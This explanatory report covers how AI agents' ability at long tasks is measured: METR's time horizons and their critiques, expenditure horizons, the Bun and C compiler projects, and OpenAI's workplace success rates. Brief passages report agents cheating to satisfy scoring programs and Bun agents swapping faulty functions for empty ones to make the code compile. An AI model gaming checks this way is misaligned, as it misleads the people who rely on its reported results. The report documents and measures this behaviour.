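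METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt the tasks, and they made more than 800 attempts over 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. This gives a slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. METR's researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no times from successful attempts.

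Each agent then attempted every task about eight times. METR counts each attempt as a pass or a failure, and where a task has a graded score, an attempt passes if it reaches a level based on human performance. The last step is to fit the S-shaped log-logistic curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the task's human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β is the slope.

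The results in this table are invented. An agent attempts ten tasks at each of five lengths, once each.

| Human time | Tasks passed (invented) | Success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 9 of 10 | 92% |
| 16 minutes | 8 of 10 | 77% |
| 64 minutes | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 256 minutes (4.3 hours) | 2 of 10 | 23% |
| 1,024 minutes (17 hours) | 1 of 10 | 8% |

The curve that makes these results most likely has h = 64 minutes and β = 0.86. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the odds on this curve are (h/t)^β. The odds reach 4 to 1 when the task is shorter than h by a factor of 4^(1/0.86), or about 5, so the agent's 80% horizon is about 13 minutes. Real agents also have 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

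The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is so wide because tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate reaches 80% only on tasks so short that few are beyond its ability.

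### Whose two hours

A two-hour horizon means that an agent has an even chance of completing test tasks that take people about two hours, not that it can work for two hours. The people METR timed had never seen the tasks before, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. The agent therefore won't necessarily have an even chance at everything that an employee familiar with the work does in two hours.

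Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own code as the people who maintain it. The agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. If the same ratio held for the billing program, an agent with a three-hour horizon would have an even chance at repairs that take the company's long-serving engineer between 10 and 36 minutes.

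The horizon also depends on which tasks the testers choose. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles. It treats the resulting horizons as summaries of one benchmark, and says they would change with different people, puzzles or attempts. METR's curve and a simple exponential ranked the models similarly and gave horizons of similar size. As in the dispute over hazard rates, a good fit is therefore little evidence about why models fail.

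### From seconds to hours

GPT-2, from 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, while o3, from 2025, had one of about 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the best models' horizons had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trusted this rate more than any single model's horizon. If METR happened to pick unusually easy one-hour tasks, every model's horizon would be overestimated, but the growth rate would hardly change.

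The rate at which horizons grow varies between benchmarks. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, and every 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the human completion times. The SWE-bench times were guesses at how long engineers who already knew the code would take, and they may have been too low for the easier bugs.

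As horizons grew, the ways agents failed also changed. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later model trained to reason before answering. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its runs, and o1 did so in two. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with GPT-4's eight. The comparison is imperfect because o1 failed on harder tasks, but it fits the view that much of the growth in horizons came from agents recovering from mistakes.

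METR (2026) revised the measurements in January with Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228 tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved the tests to different software for running agents, which had a fairly small effect. The table shows 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | First version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
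|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

With the new tasks, older models' time horizons fell and newer models' rose, which made progress look faster. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Some of the apparent acceleration therefore came from changing the test, although the first version of the test had also shown faster growth in recent years.

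The new long tasks considerably narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks, so the part of the scale that mattered most for new models rested mainly on estimates of how long people would take.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps the parameters of a fitted curve from taking extreme values. Such a penalty tends to flatten the curve, and when an agent passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The values in the table predate it.

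### Running out of hard tasks

METR's method needs both tasks that an agent passes and tasks that it fails, but by early 2026 the best models were passing nearly all of METR's tasks. METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, warned that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

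For example, suppose the invented agent in the earlier table had passed every task of up to 64 minutes and nine of the ten tasks at each of the two longest lengths. The fitted curve would reach 50% at about 175 hours, ten times the length of the longest task in the test. If the agent then failed one more 17-hour task, the estimated horizon would drop to about 53 hours, less than a third of its previous value.

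In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a best horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under about 15 hours. Seven weeks later, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take that noisy estimate literally but still judged the forecast much too conservative.

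In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. The result shows that Mythos was very good at the tasks METR had, but not how much longer a task it could have completed. In *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, fasterplease mentions METR's warning about noise but also describes many excited posts about the result.

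METR also has to decide how to score an agent that cheats, for example by finding a way to satisfy the scoring program without doing the work. It uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which human reviewers check and rescore if necessary. In June 2026, METR got three different estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored cheating.

For example, suppose the invented agent cheats to pass two of the 4.3-hour tasks and two of the 17-hour tasks that it would otherwise have failed. If METR counts those attempts as failures, the 50% horizon stays at 64 minutes. If METR leaves them out, the horizon is about 72 minutes, and if it counts them as passes, about two and a quarter hours. Counting just four cheated attempts out of 50 as passes is enough to double the horizon because they fall on long tasks, where the agent has few other passes.

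Counting cheating as failure is the natural choice if the horizon is meant to measure what a customer can rely on. But it may underestimate ability, because an agent that cheated might have completed the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat.

### The November 2026 update

Kinniment and colleagues released TH2, a new version of the measurements, on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America, it adds more open-ended work, such as the judgment tasks, and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the earlier collection.

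Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The report gives a doubling time for task length of 3.6 months, or about 110 days. That is between the figures METR calculated in January, which were 89 days for the period since 2024 and 131 days for the period since 2023. Because the tasks and models have changed, the comparison can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed down.

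The two reported figures fit the earlier measurements. At that pace, 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February would grow to about 46 hours by September, when OpenAI released Astra. But the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide that a much faster or slower trend would also have fitted.

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend and expected horizons to pass one month of work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Going from 40 hours to 167 takes about two doublings. At 3.6 months each, they would take until the spring of 2027, more than a year before the early end of that range.

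It is harder to measure how long people take on long tasks. In the earlier collection, METR typically had about four people attempt each task. For a 40-hour task, that would require 160 hours of expert work, and more if some experts failed. Estimating the time takes much less work, but if METR's researchers think a task takes 40 hours when it takes 20, the horizon of an agent that can barely complete it will be twice as long as it should be.

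Nine days after the update, ErnestScribbler (2026) posted an independent analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, that tested how much such errors matter. METR treats each human time as exact, although it may come from a few attempts or a guess. When ErnestScribbler allowed for this uncertainty, the intervals around models' horizons widened by 14%. If METR's testers were all faster or slower than usual by as much as individual testers typically differ, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3.

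METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its average. On the longer tasks in the original collection, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. When someone gives up after ten hours, that shows the task can take longer than ten hours, but METR's figure doesn't reflect it. Accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, so METR's method may underestimate what models can do, at least in this respect.

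None of these changes moved the doubling time by more than 10%. This makes sense, because if all human times are wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon is too, which shifts the line on the chart up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length is more serious because it does change the slope. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best testers, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

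### Whether every doubling is worth the same

A straight line on METR's chart means that horizons multiply by the same factor in equal periods. Many readers infer that equal steps on the chart represent equal progress. Drew Nguyen and Fithian tested that inference in their October 2026 reanalysis of METR's data.

They used item-response theory, which the designers of school exams use to work out how hard each question is from which students get it right. In the same way, Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI from which systems complete it. In simplified form, their model is

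ln(odds of success) = a − b × d(t),

where a represents the system's ability, d(t) is the typical difficulty of tasks that take a person time t, and b is the same for every system. METR's method assumes that d(t) rises by the same amount with each doubling of t. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine its shape, which is how they found the nearly flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. Elsewhere, the shape is close to METR's assumption.

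Suppose that 30-minute tasks are one point harder than 3-minute tasks, and 5-hour tasks are ten points harder than 30-minute tasks. If AI systems gain one point of ability a month, their horizon will grow from 3 to 30 minutes in one month and then take ten months to reach 5 hours. Both increases are tenfold, so someone watching only the horizon would think progress had suddenly slowed, even though ability had grown at the same rate throughout.

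Nguyen and Fithian tested their model by fitting it to some families of tasks and predicting results on the others. The model did better than METR's type of curve on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for those systems were outside METR's 95% intervals. They found that a rise in horizon from 4 to 15 minutes represented a much smaller gain in ability than other increases of about the same factor.

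Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They plotted each system's estimated ability without converting it into human time, and the rescaled chart looked almost identical to METR's. METR's chart therefore seems to be a good record of growing ability at software tasks, even where its conversion into minutes is poor.

The flat stretch mainly affects the older part of the chart. By Lee's account, GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks in March 2023 and o1 could do 40-minute tasks in December 2024, so leading models passed through the stretch between those dates. Doublings from an hour to about a day are easier to compare with one another. The longest tasks in the data take 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising in the same way beyond that. If week-long software tasks are barely harder for AI than two-day ones, horizons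 could rise quickly with little real progress. If they are much harder, perhaps because they need the separate skills that Newman describes, horizons could stall while models keep improving.

### Objections to the chart

Witkin objects that METR's tasks are too unlike real work. He points to their automatic scoring and lack of resource limits, and quotes METR's admission that they involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with and that mistakes rarely carry a penalty. An agent that breaks something in a METR task can usually try again, but it couldn't take back wrong invoices sent to thousands of customers.

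Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent works, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But success improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. This is a reasonable answer to the view that progress is confined to tidy problems, but a weaker answer to Witkin, because a program had to be able to score even the messiest tasks. METR has since found that success drops substantially when people judge the agent's work as a whole, and the November update includes some tasks judged this way.

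Witkin also criticises the human times, which he says come from an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of METR's peers. METR describes its testers openly, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Such people are probably faster than the average programmer, which would make tasks look shorter and models less capable. But they were also unfamiliar with the code, which made them slower than the people who normally do the work. There is no reason to expect these opposite biases to cancel out.

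The small sample mainly affects estimates of individual horizons. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR has only a few people per task and no usable human time for 29% of tasks, so it can't be sure whether a model's horizon is two hours or four. The doubling time is much less affected, as ErnestScribbler's analysis shows. However, METR's shift towards longer tasks has made it rely more on estimates, so Witkin's criticism is more relevant now than it was for the first version of the chart.

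In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the excitement over Mythos Preview in May 2026, Marcus objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar. He points out that a chart based on it can't show whether an agent is reliable, and adds that if METR required 80% or 95%, its existing tasks would still be hard enough. He appears to be right about 80%, since Naam gives Mythos an 80% horizon of 4 hours, well within the range that METR's tasks cover.

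METR publishes 80% horizons, which have doubled about as fast as 50% horizons (every 204 days in the original paper, compared with 207). If the 80% horizon is always one-fifth of the 50% horizon, it is 2.3 doublings behind. That is about 16 months at the original pace and a little over eight months at 3.6 months per doubling. On these figures, requiring a higher success rate delays useful agents but does not prevent them.

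The same argument is weaker at 99%, although METR expects a similar trend there. METR has too few tasks to measure a 99% horizon, and a few broken ones would distort the result. If the scoring program wrongly rejects correct answers on 2% of tasks, even a perfect agent can't reach 99%. So Marcus is right that nobody has shown the trend holds at the reliability many businesses need.

He also points out that the chart covers only software. His counterexample is the task of watching a two-hour film that nobody has seen and discussing its plot sensibly. METR agrees that the horizon doesn't apply to everything a person can do in the same time. Kwa and colleagues' paper, first released as *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, now has "Software" in its title. In later work on other fields, METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all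 economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

In some fields, human time may not be a useful scale. Nguyen and Fithian mention a METR study of video understanding, close to Marcus's film example, in which the time a task took people was only weakly related to whether AI succeeded. They also cite later research that found the same weak relationship across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If short tasks are about as hard for AI as long ones, a small gain in ability can produce a very large jump in the horizon. METR's choice of software tasks therefore limits what the chart can show, but it is also part of why the method works.

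Marcus also argues that much of the recent progress comes from tools and harnesses, not better models. When METR switched to new testing software, o3's horizon on the original tasks fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. These differences are small compared with the growth from year to year. But both setups gave the models tools, so the comparison can't show how much of the progress depended on having tools.

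### Measuring in money

METR has also proposed a measure that doesn't require knowing how long each task takes a person. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains that the agent is better value below this budget and the person is better value above it. The idea comes from METR's earlier tests, in which agents made quick, cheap gains at first but fell behind people as budgets grew.

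METR estimated the human work behind the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of human work for each 1% gain in speed, which would cost roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

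Six models then worked on the problem separately, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and running costs. They started from the 78th record, a program that people had already spent nearly two years refining. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. METR estimates that people would have gained about 4% for $10,000.

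The expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At $2,500 per 1%, a person would gain about 1.3% for $3,300, so the best agent must have gained about the same after spending that much. It improved little more with the rest of its budget. The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle be used, but that many of them weren't very original.

This measure has some advantages for studying long work. It gives an agent credit for partial progress, whereas METR's time horizon counts each attempt as a pass or a failure. It also shows directly whether more time and money keep producing results, which matters a lot for an agent that might work for weeks. And it includes the cost of experiments, which can be a large part of the expense of AI research.

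METR acknowledges that the human side of the comparison is very uncertain. The contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and that time is hard to add up afterwards. If people really needed $5,000 per 1%, the best agent's horizon would roughly double without any change in what it did. Wages and computing prices also affect the result, so a fall in the price of a model could raise its expenditure horizon even if its abilities stayed the same.

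The comparison may also be unfair to the agents. Many volunteers built on one another's records, while each model worked alone. An agent's progress might level off because it runs out of good ideas, or because it can't learn from anyone else's.

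## What long runs and workplace records show

Some companies already give agents whole projects, and one such project closely resembles the billing migration. In May 2026, agents translated Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, about nine times as many as the billing program. The agents took 11 days. Sumner (2026), who created Bun and supervised the agents, estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

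Sumner isn't a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and made the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. But outsiders can check part of his account. Willison (2026) searched a copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, so the translated program is in everyday use.

### Translating half a million lines

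Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude saved the decisions in a guide for the other agents. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others looked for mistakes. The reviewers saw only the new code and had instructions to assume it was wrong. A fourth agent then made the corrections. At the peak, 64 agents were working at once.

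According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, translating the files took about two days. None of the code worked at that point, and the agents spent the other nine days getting it to compile, run and pass Bun's tests. The compiler found about 16,000 errors, or one for every 33 lines of the old program. The project could recover from that many errors because the compiler gave the location of each, so the agents could divide up the list and work through it. The tests did the same for errors the compiler couldn't detect. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23. This is practical evidence that detecting and repairing errors can matter more than avoiding them.

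For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Within two minutes of starting on the full set of files, agents working in the same copy of the code were shelving and erasing one another's changes. Later, when they had to get the program to compile, they began replacing faulty functions with empty ones. Sumner stopped this by telling the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation.

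The finished program passed every test, but users still found faults. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one, and says his team has fixed them all. In one case, an agent had temporarily set the size of a table to 64 instead of 2,048 and left a note that a later phase would supply the real value. The agents forgot to do this, and no test detected the omission. As a result, Bun could handle only about 270,000 long filenames instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects exceeded the limit.

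### Writing a compiler from scratch

Three months earlier, Anthropic had tried a project with no old program to translate. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, which turns C code into instructions a processor can run. They worked for two weeks in nearly 2,000 sessions, each starting with an empty context. The compiler could compile the Linux operating system for three types of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

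InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) describes a project that still involved human intervention. Carlini left the coding decisions to the agents but put a lot of work into the tests and the harness. When new features began to break old ones, he added stricter checks that ran on every change.

The agents got stuck when they tried to compile Linux. Until then, each could pick a different failing test, but compiling Linux was one large task, so all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. A person, Carlini, had to work out how to turn it back into many short tasks. He compiled most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the new one. If Linux then failed, the fault had to be in that selection.

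The compiler still has serious shortcomings. It relies on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, because its own code for that stage exceeded 60 kilobytes and the limit is 32. The programs it compiles run more slowly than those GCC compiles with all optimisation turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these shortcomings but often failed, because new features and repairs kept breaking existing features. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's ability.

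| | Bun translation | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of old code | 100,000 lines of new code |
| Duration | 11 days | Two weeks |
| Cost at list prices | About $165,000 | Just under $20,000 |
| Agents at once | Up to 64 | 16 |
| Tests | About 60,000, written for the old version | Public test suites, with GCC as a reference |
| Human role | One engineer supervising | One researcher building tests and harness |
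| Known defects | 19 regressions, since fixed | Needs GCC for some parts, slow output, fragile to changes |

In both projects, much of the coherence came from outside the agents. Bun already had a design, which Sumner deliberately kept, so an agent could translate one file without understanding the whole program. The compiler had no design to copy, but it had a precise standard of success. These results support Ngo's view that long projects can break down into separate parts, at least when someone has already worked out what the parts are. They are weaker evidence against Newman, who thinks working out the parts is what makes large projects hard. Chris Lattner, who created a widely used set of compiler tools, reached a similar view after reviewing the C compiler's code. According to Willison (2026), he was generally impressed and expects AI to take over translation and rewriting while design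 becomes more important.

The Bun project also doesn't establish a time horizon of three person-years. It was one attempt, with a supervisor, and people rarely write long articles about projects where their agents failed. At Bun's cost per line, translating the billing program would cost about $18,500, but the company would first need tests that could catch a wrong invoice.

### Work with no answer to compare against

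Agents have done much worse when a person judges the result. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues released the *Remote Labor Index*, a collection of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. They asked whether a reasonable client would accept an agent's work in place of the professional's. The best agent's work met that standard on 2.5% of projects. All the agents in that first test are now old, so the score is a poor guide to what current models can do, but it shows how far behind agents were on such work when they could already write substantial programs.

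In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave newer agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and the reviewers may have been hard to convince of answers that differed from their own. Even so, the agents failed at the part of the work that no test suite covered.

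Mathematics falls in between, because other people can check a proof but may need a long time to do it. In October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results from an internal model, including computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after someone found a sign error that undermined one argument and other work that depended on it. The company also revised fourteen other manuscripts.

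### OpenAI's records of ordinary work

Records of everyday use can show how often agents fail, which showpiece projects can't. Of the research tasks at OpenAI estimated to take a person two to four hours, agents completed 23% without help in March 2026 and 46% in October. For tasks estimated to take four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

Both the successes and the durations are estimates. For an earlier report in September, OpenAI had an AI agent judge whether each task had succeeded. It grouped the tasks by the time a person would probably need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. The November figures use an updated method, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), but durations still depend on estimates of human effort. Leaving out uncertain cases probably favours work that is easy to check. If an agent writes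 a plausible research plan and nobody finds out whether it was good, the plan counts as neither a success nor a failure.

Success varied widely with the kind of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian article on the report, gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested. Agents launched training runs successfully 35% of the time.

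This spread makes the overall trend hard to interpret, because researchers may have changed what they delegate, as OpenAI warns. Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring, at which agents succeed 79% of the time, and code for running finished models, at which they succeed 25% of the time. The same model would succeed at 30% of tasks overall if a tenth of them were monitoring, and at 52% if half were. Some of the improvement since March could therefore come from researchers learning what to ask for. If researchers instead trusted better agents with harder tasks, the trend could understate how much the agents improved.

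Anthropic's own measure avoids part of this problem. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate covers all such work, weighted by the human time it would take, so delegating a few easier tasks wouldn't raise it much. But Claude supplied some of the ratings, and The Rundown AI points out that leading a task means doing most of it under human supervision, which is less demanding than finishing it alone.

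Supervision makes a large difference on longer tasks. In September, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. If that proportion still held in October, a 35% success rate without help would imply a rate above 70% when help was allowed. The two reports used different methods, so this estimate is rough, but it could explain why researchers value agents that usually fail when left alone. In an internal poll reported by Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

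OpenAI's figures also leave out most of the judgment in research. According to the September report, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced. The researchers interviewed in November said people had supplied all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. Those working on pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had developed some ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

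### A curve through OpenAI's results

A rough calculation, which isn't OpenAI's own, can test whether a constant hazard fits these success rates. If tasks of two to four hours all take three hours, and tasks of four to eight hours all take six, then under a constant hazard a six-hour task is as hard as two three-hour tasks in a row. In October, agents completed 46% of the shorter tasks, so they should have completed 0.46 × 0.46, or 21%, of the longer ones, but they completed 35%.

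A Weibull curve, which allows the hazard to change with task length, can pass through both points. Its shape parameter is

k = ln(ln 0.35 / ln 0.46) / ln 2,

which is about 0.435. METR's log-logistic curve can also pass through both points, and the two disagree about everything outside them.

| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 3-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 6-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
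| 6-hour success with a constant hazard | 5% | 21% |
| 50% horizon, Weibull | 37 minutes | 2.3 hours |
| 50% horizon, log-logistic | 54 minutes | 2.4 hours |
| 80% horizon, Weibull | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 80% horizon, log-logistic | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

Agents did much better on the longer tasks than a constant hazard predicts, so there is no sign here of an extra weakness after four hours. But as with METR's data, this result could arise without agents becoming more reliable as they work, if they are good at some tasks and bad at others. Researchers may also take more care to choose a task that suits the agent when handing over a day's work than an afternoon's. Finally, errors in the estimated durations would put some tasks in the wrong group, which would bring the two success rates closer together.

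The October estimates of the 50% horizon agree because two to four hours is close to the task length at which agents succeeded half the time. The 80% horizon is extrapolated to tasks of a few minutes, far from either measured point, so it depends heavily on the curve chosen.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

These workplace horizons are far shorter than the ones on METR's chart. Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is growing. When Google announced its Gemini 4 Argon model, it published success rates by task length for a single period. Naam reads these as showing that agents at Google succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes. His figure for OpenAI is 16 minutes, after raising it to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools.

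Naam estimates the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many tests of AI models. Among models that METR has tested, the 80% horizon has doubled with each gain of about five points. This gives horizons of roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times the workplace figures at those companies. In Naam's comparison, the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

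Naam's benchmark figure for OpenAI is a reasonable estimate, though not a measurement. If the working week reported for recent models on METR's November tests is a 50% horizon, the 80% horizon would be about a fifth as long, or eight hours. So there is a large gap to explain.

Much of the gap probably arises because the figures describe different people. Kwa and colleagues timed people who were new to each task, whereas OpenAI's estimates presumably describe its own researchers, who know the code and the experiments. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of ten, which would leave a gap of about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google. If the factor is instead the 5- to 18-fold difference that METR found between its contractors and maintainers, the gap at OpenAI would be about twofold to sevenfold.

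The comparison also changes at 50% success. The curves fitted to OpenAI's October results give a 50% horizon of about 2.3 hours, a factor of 17 below a 40-hour working week. That gap is within the range METR found between contractors and maintainers, so familiarity with the work could explain all of it. This assumes that OpenAI's estimates are for insiders, and it relies on a METR result reported second-hand.

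Ambiguous and impossible requests help explain why the gap is larger at 80%. Suppose an agent's success follows the Weibull curve for October, with an 80% horizon of 10 minutes, and then one request in ten becomes impossible, for example because a file is missing. To succeed at 80% of all requests, the agent must now succeed at 89% of the possible ones, which it can do only on tasks up to just over two minutes long. Its 80% horizon falls by three-quarters, while its 50% horizon falls only from 2.3 hours to 1.6. Naam's adjustment is meant to correct for this, but a small error in the estimated share of bad requests would change the result a lot.

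A benchmark removes such requests before testing, and Lee notes that its tasks are also self-contained, whereas real ones are often connected to other work. Naam's lower numbers are more useful for deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a billing program, because unclear instructions and missing files are part of the job. They are less useful for judging the model itself. An agent that needs an answer halfway through has arguably done nothing wrong if a colleague would have asked the same question before starting, but its success would not count under OpenAI's measure of unaided work.

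Which tasks researchers give to agents could bias the comparison in either direction. Researchers can keep for themselves the work that agents do badly, which raises the workplace success rate. They can also lower it by handing over tedious bugs they have failed to fix and keeping quick jobs that would take longer to explain than to do. Nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger.

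Naam's claim that the gap is growing is harder to support. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. But four months is only about one doubling on that trend, and the result depends heavily on which curve is fitted. From March to October, the 80% horizon doubled about every four months on the Weibull curve fitted above and about every 19 months on the log-logistic. Naam's estimate needs less extrapolation because he has monthly figures for shorter tasks. At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every 3.7 months on one curve and every 5 months on the other, compared with the 3.6 months reported for METR's tests.

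OpenAI's security measures may also have affected the workplace figures for the later months. From 7 August, researchers could run Astra, then the company's strongest model, only in more secure environments, and some switched to other models. If they gave their everyday tasks to weaker agents for part of that period, the workplace figures would have lagged behind the benchmarks even if both measured ability perfectly.

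## Designing and reading a test of long-task performance

OpenAI's agents succeed less often at longer research tasks. Longer tasks also tend to be harder, vaguer, less familiar and less often checked along the way, and each of these differences can lower the success rate even if length itself has no effect.

Suppose every task depends on one decision, which the agent gets right 95% of the time if it is easy and 40% if it is hard. If the decision is hard in 10% of short tasks and 60% of long ones, the agent will complete about 90% of the short tasks and 62% of the long ones. Vague instructions can produce a similar gap even for an agent that otherwise makes no mistakes. If it has to guess between two readings in 5% of short tasks and 40% of long ones, and half its guesses are right, it will complete 97.5% of the short tasks and 80% of the long ones.

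Short tasks may also resemble the exercises a model trained on more closely than long ones do. If 80% of short tasks but only 20% of long ones are familiar, and the agent completes 95% of familiar tasks and 60% of unfamiliar ones whatever their length, its success rate is 88% on short tasks and 67% on long ones.

An agent's success rate can differ between jobs of equal length, depending on whether it can check its work. Suppose an agent translating files has a 5% chance of making an error in each one, and repairs 90% of the errors that tests reveal. If tests run after each file, it has a 90% chance of translating 20 files without a lasting error. Without tests, the chance is 36%. Large projects often have parts that nobody can test until the end, so they lose more work to unrepaired errors.

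Scoring errors can produce the same pattern. If a scoring program wrongly rejects 1% of correct parts, a perfect agent will pass a task with one check 99% of the time and a task with 50 checks only 61% of the time.

### Comparing a long run with its parts

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes predicting an agent's success on a long task from its success on each part. Testers divide the task into stages that a program can check. They start the agent at each stage with the earlier ones already complete, then multiply the success rates for all the stages. An agent that succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time should complete all four in 41% of full runs (0.8^4). Because a hard stage lowers the prediction, comparing it with the agent's actual success rate on full runs allows for the difficulty of the stages as well as their number.

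If the agent completes only 10% of full runs, something else is going wrong. Peng and colleagues call the gap the horizon residual:

residual = ln(predicted success / observed success).

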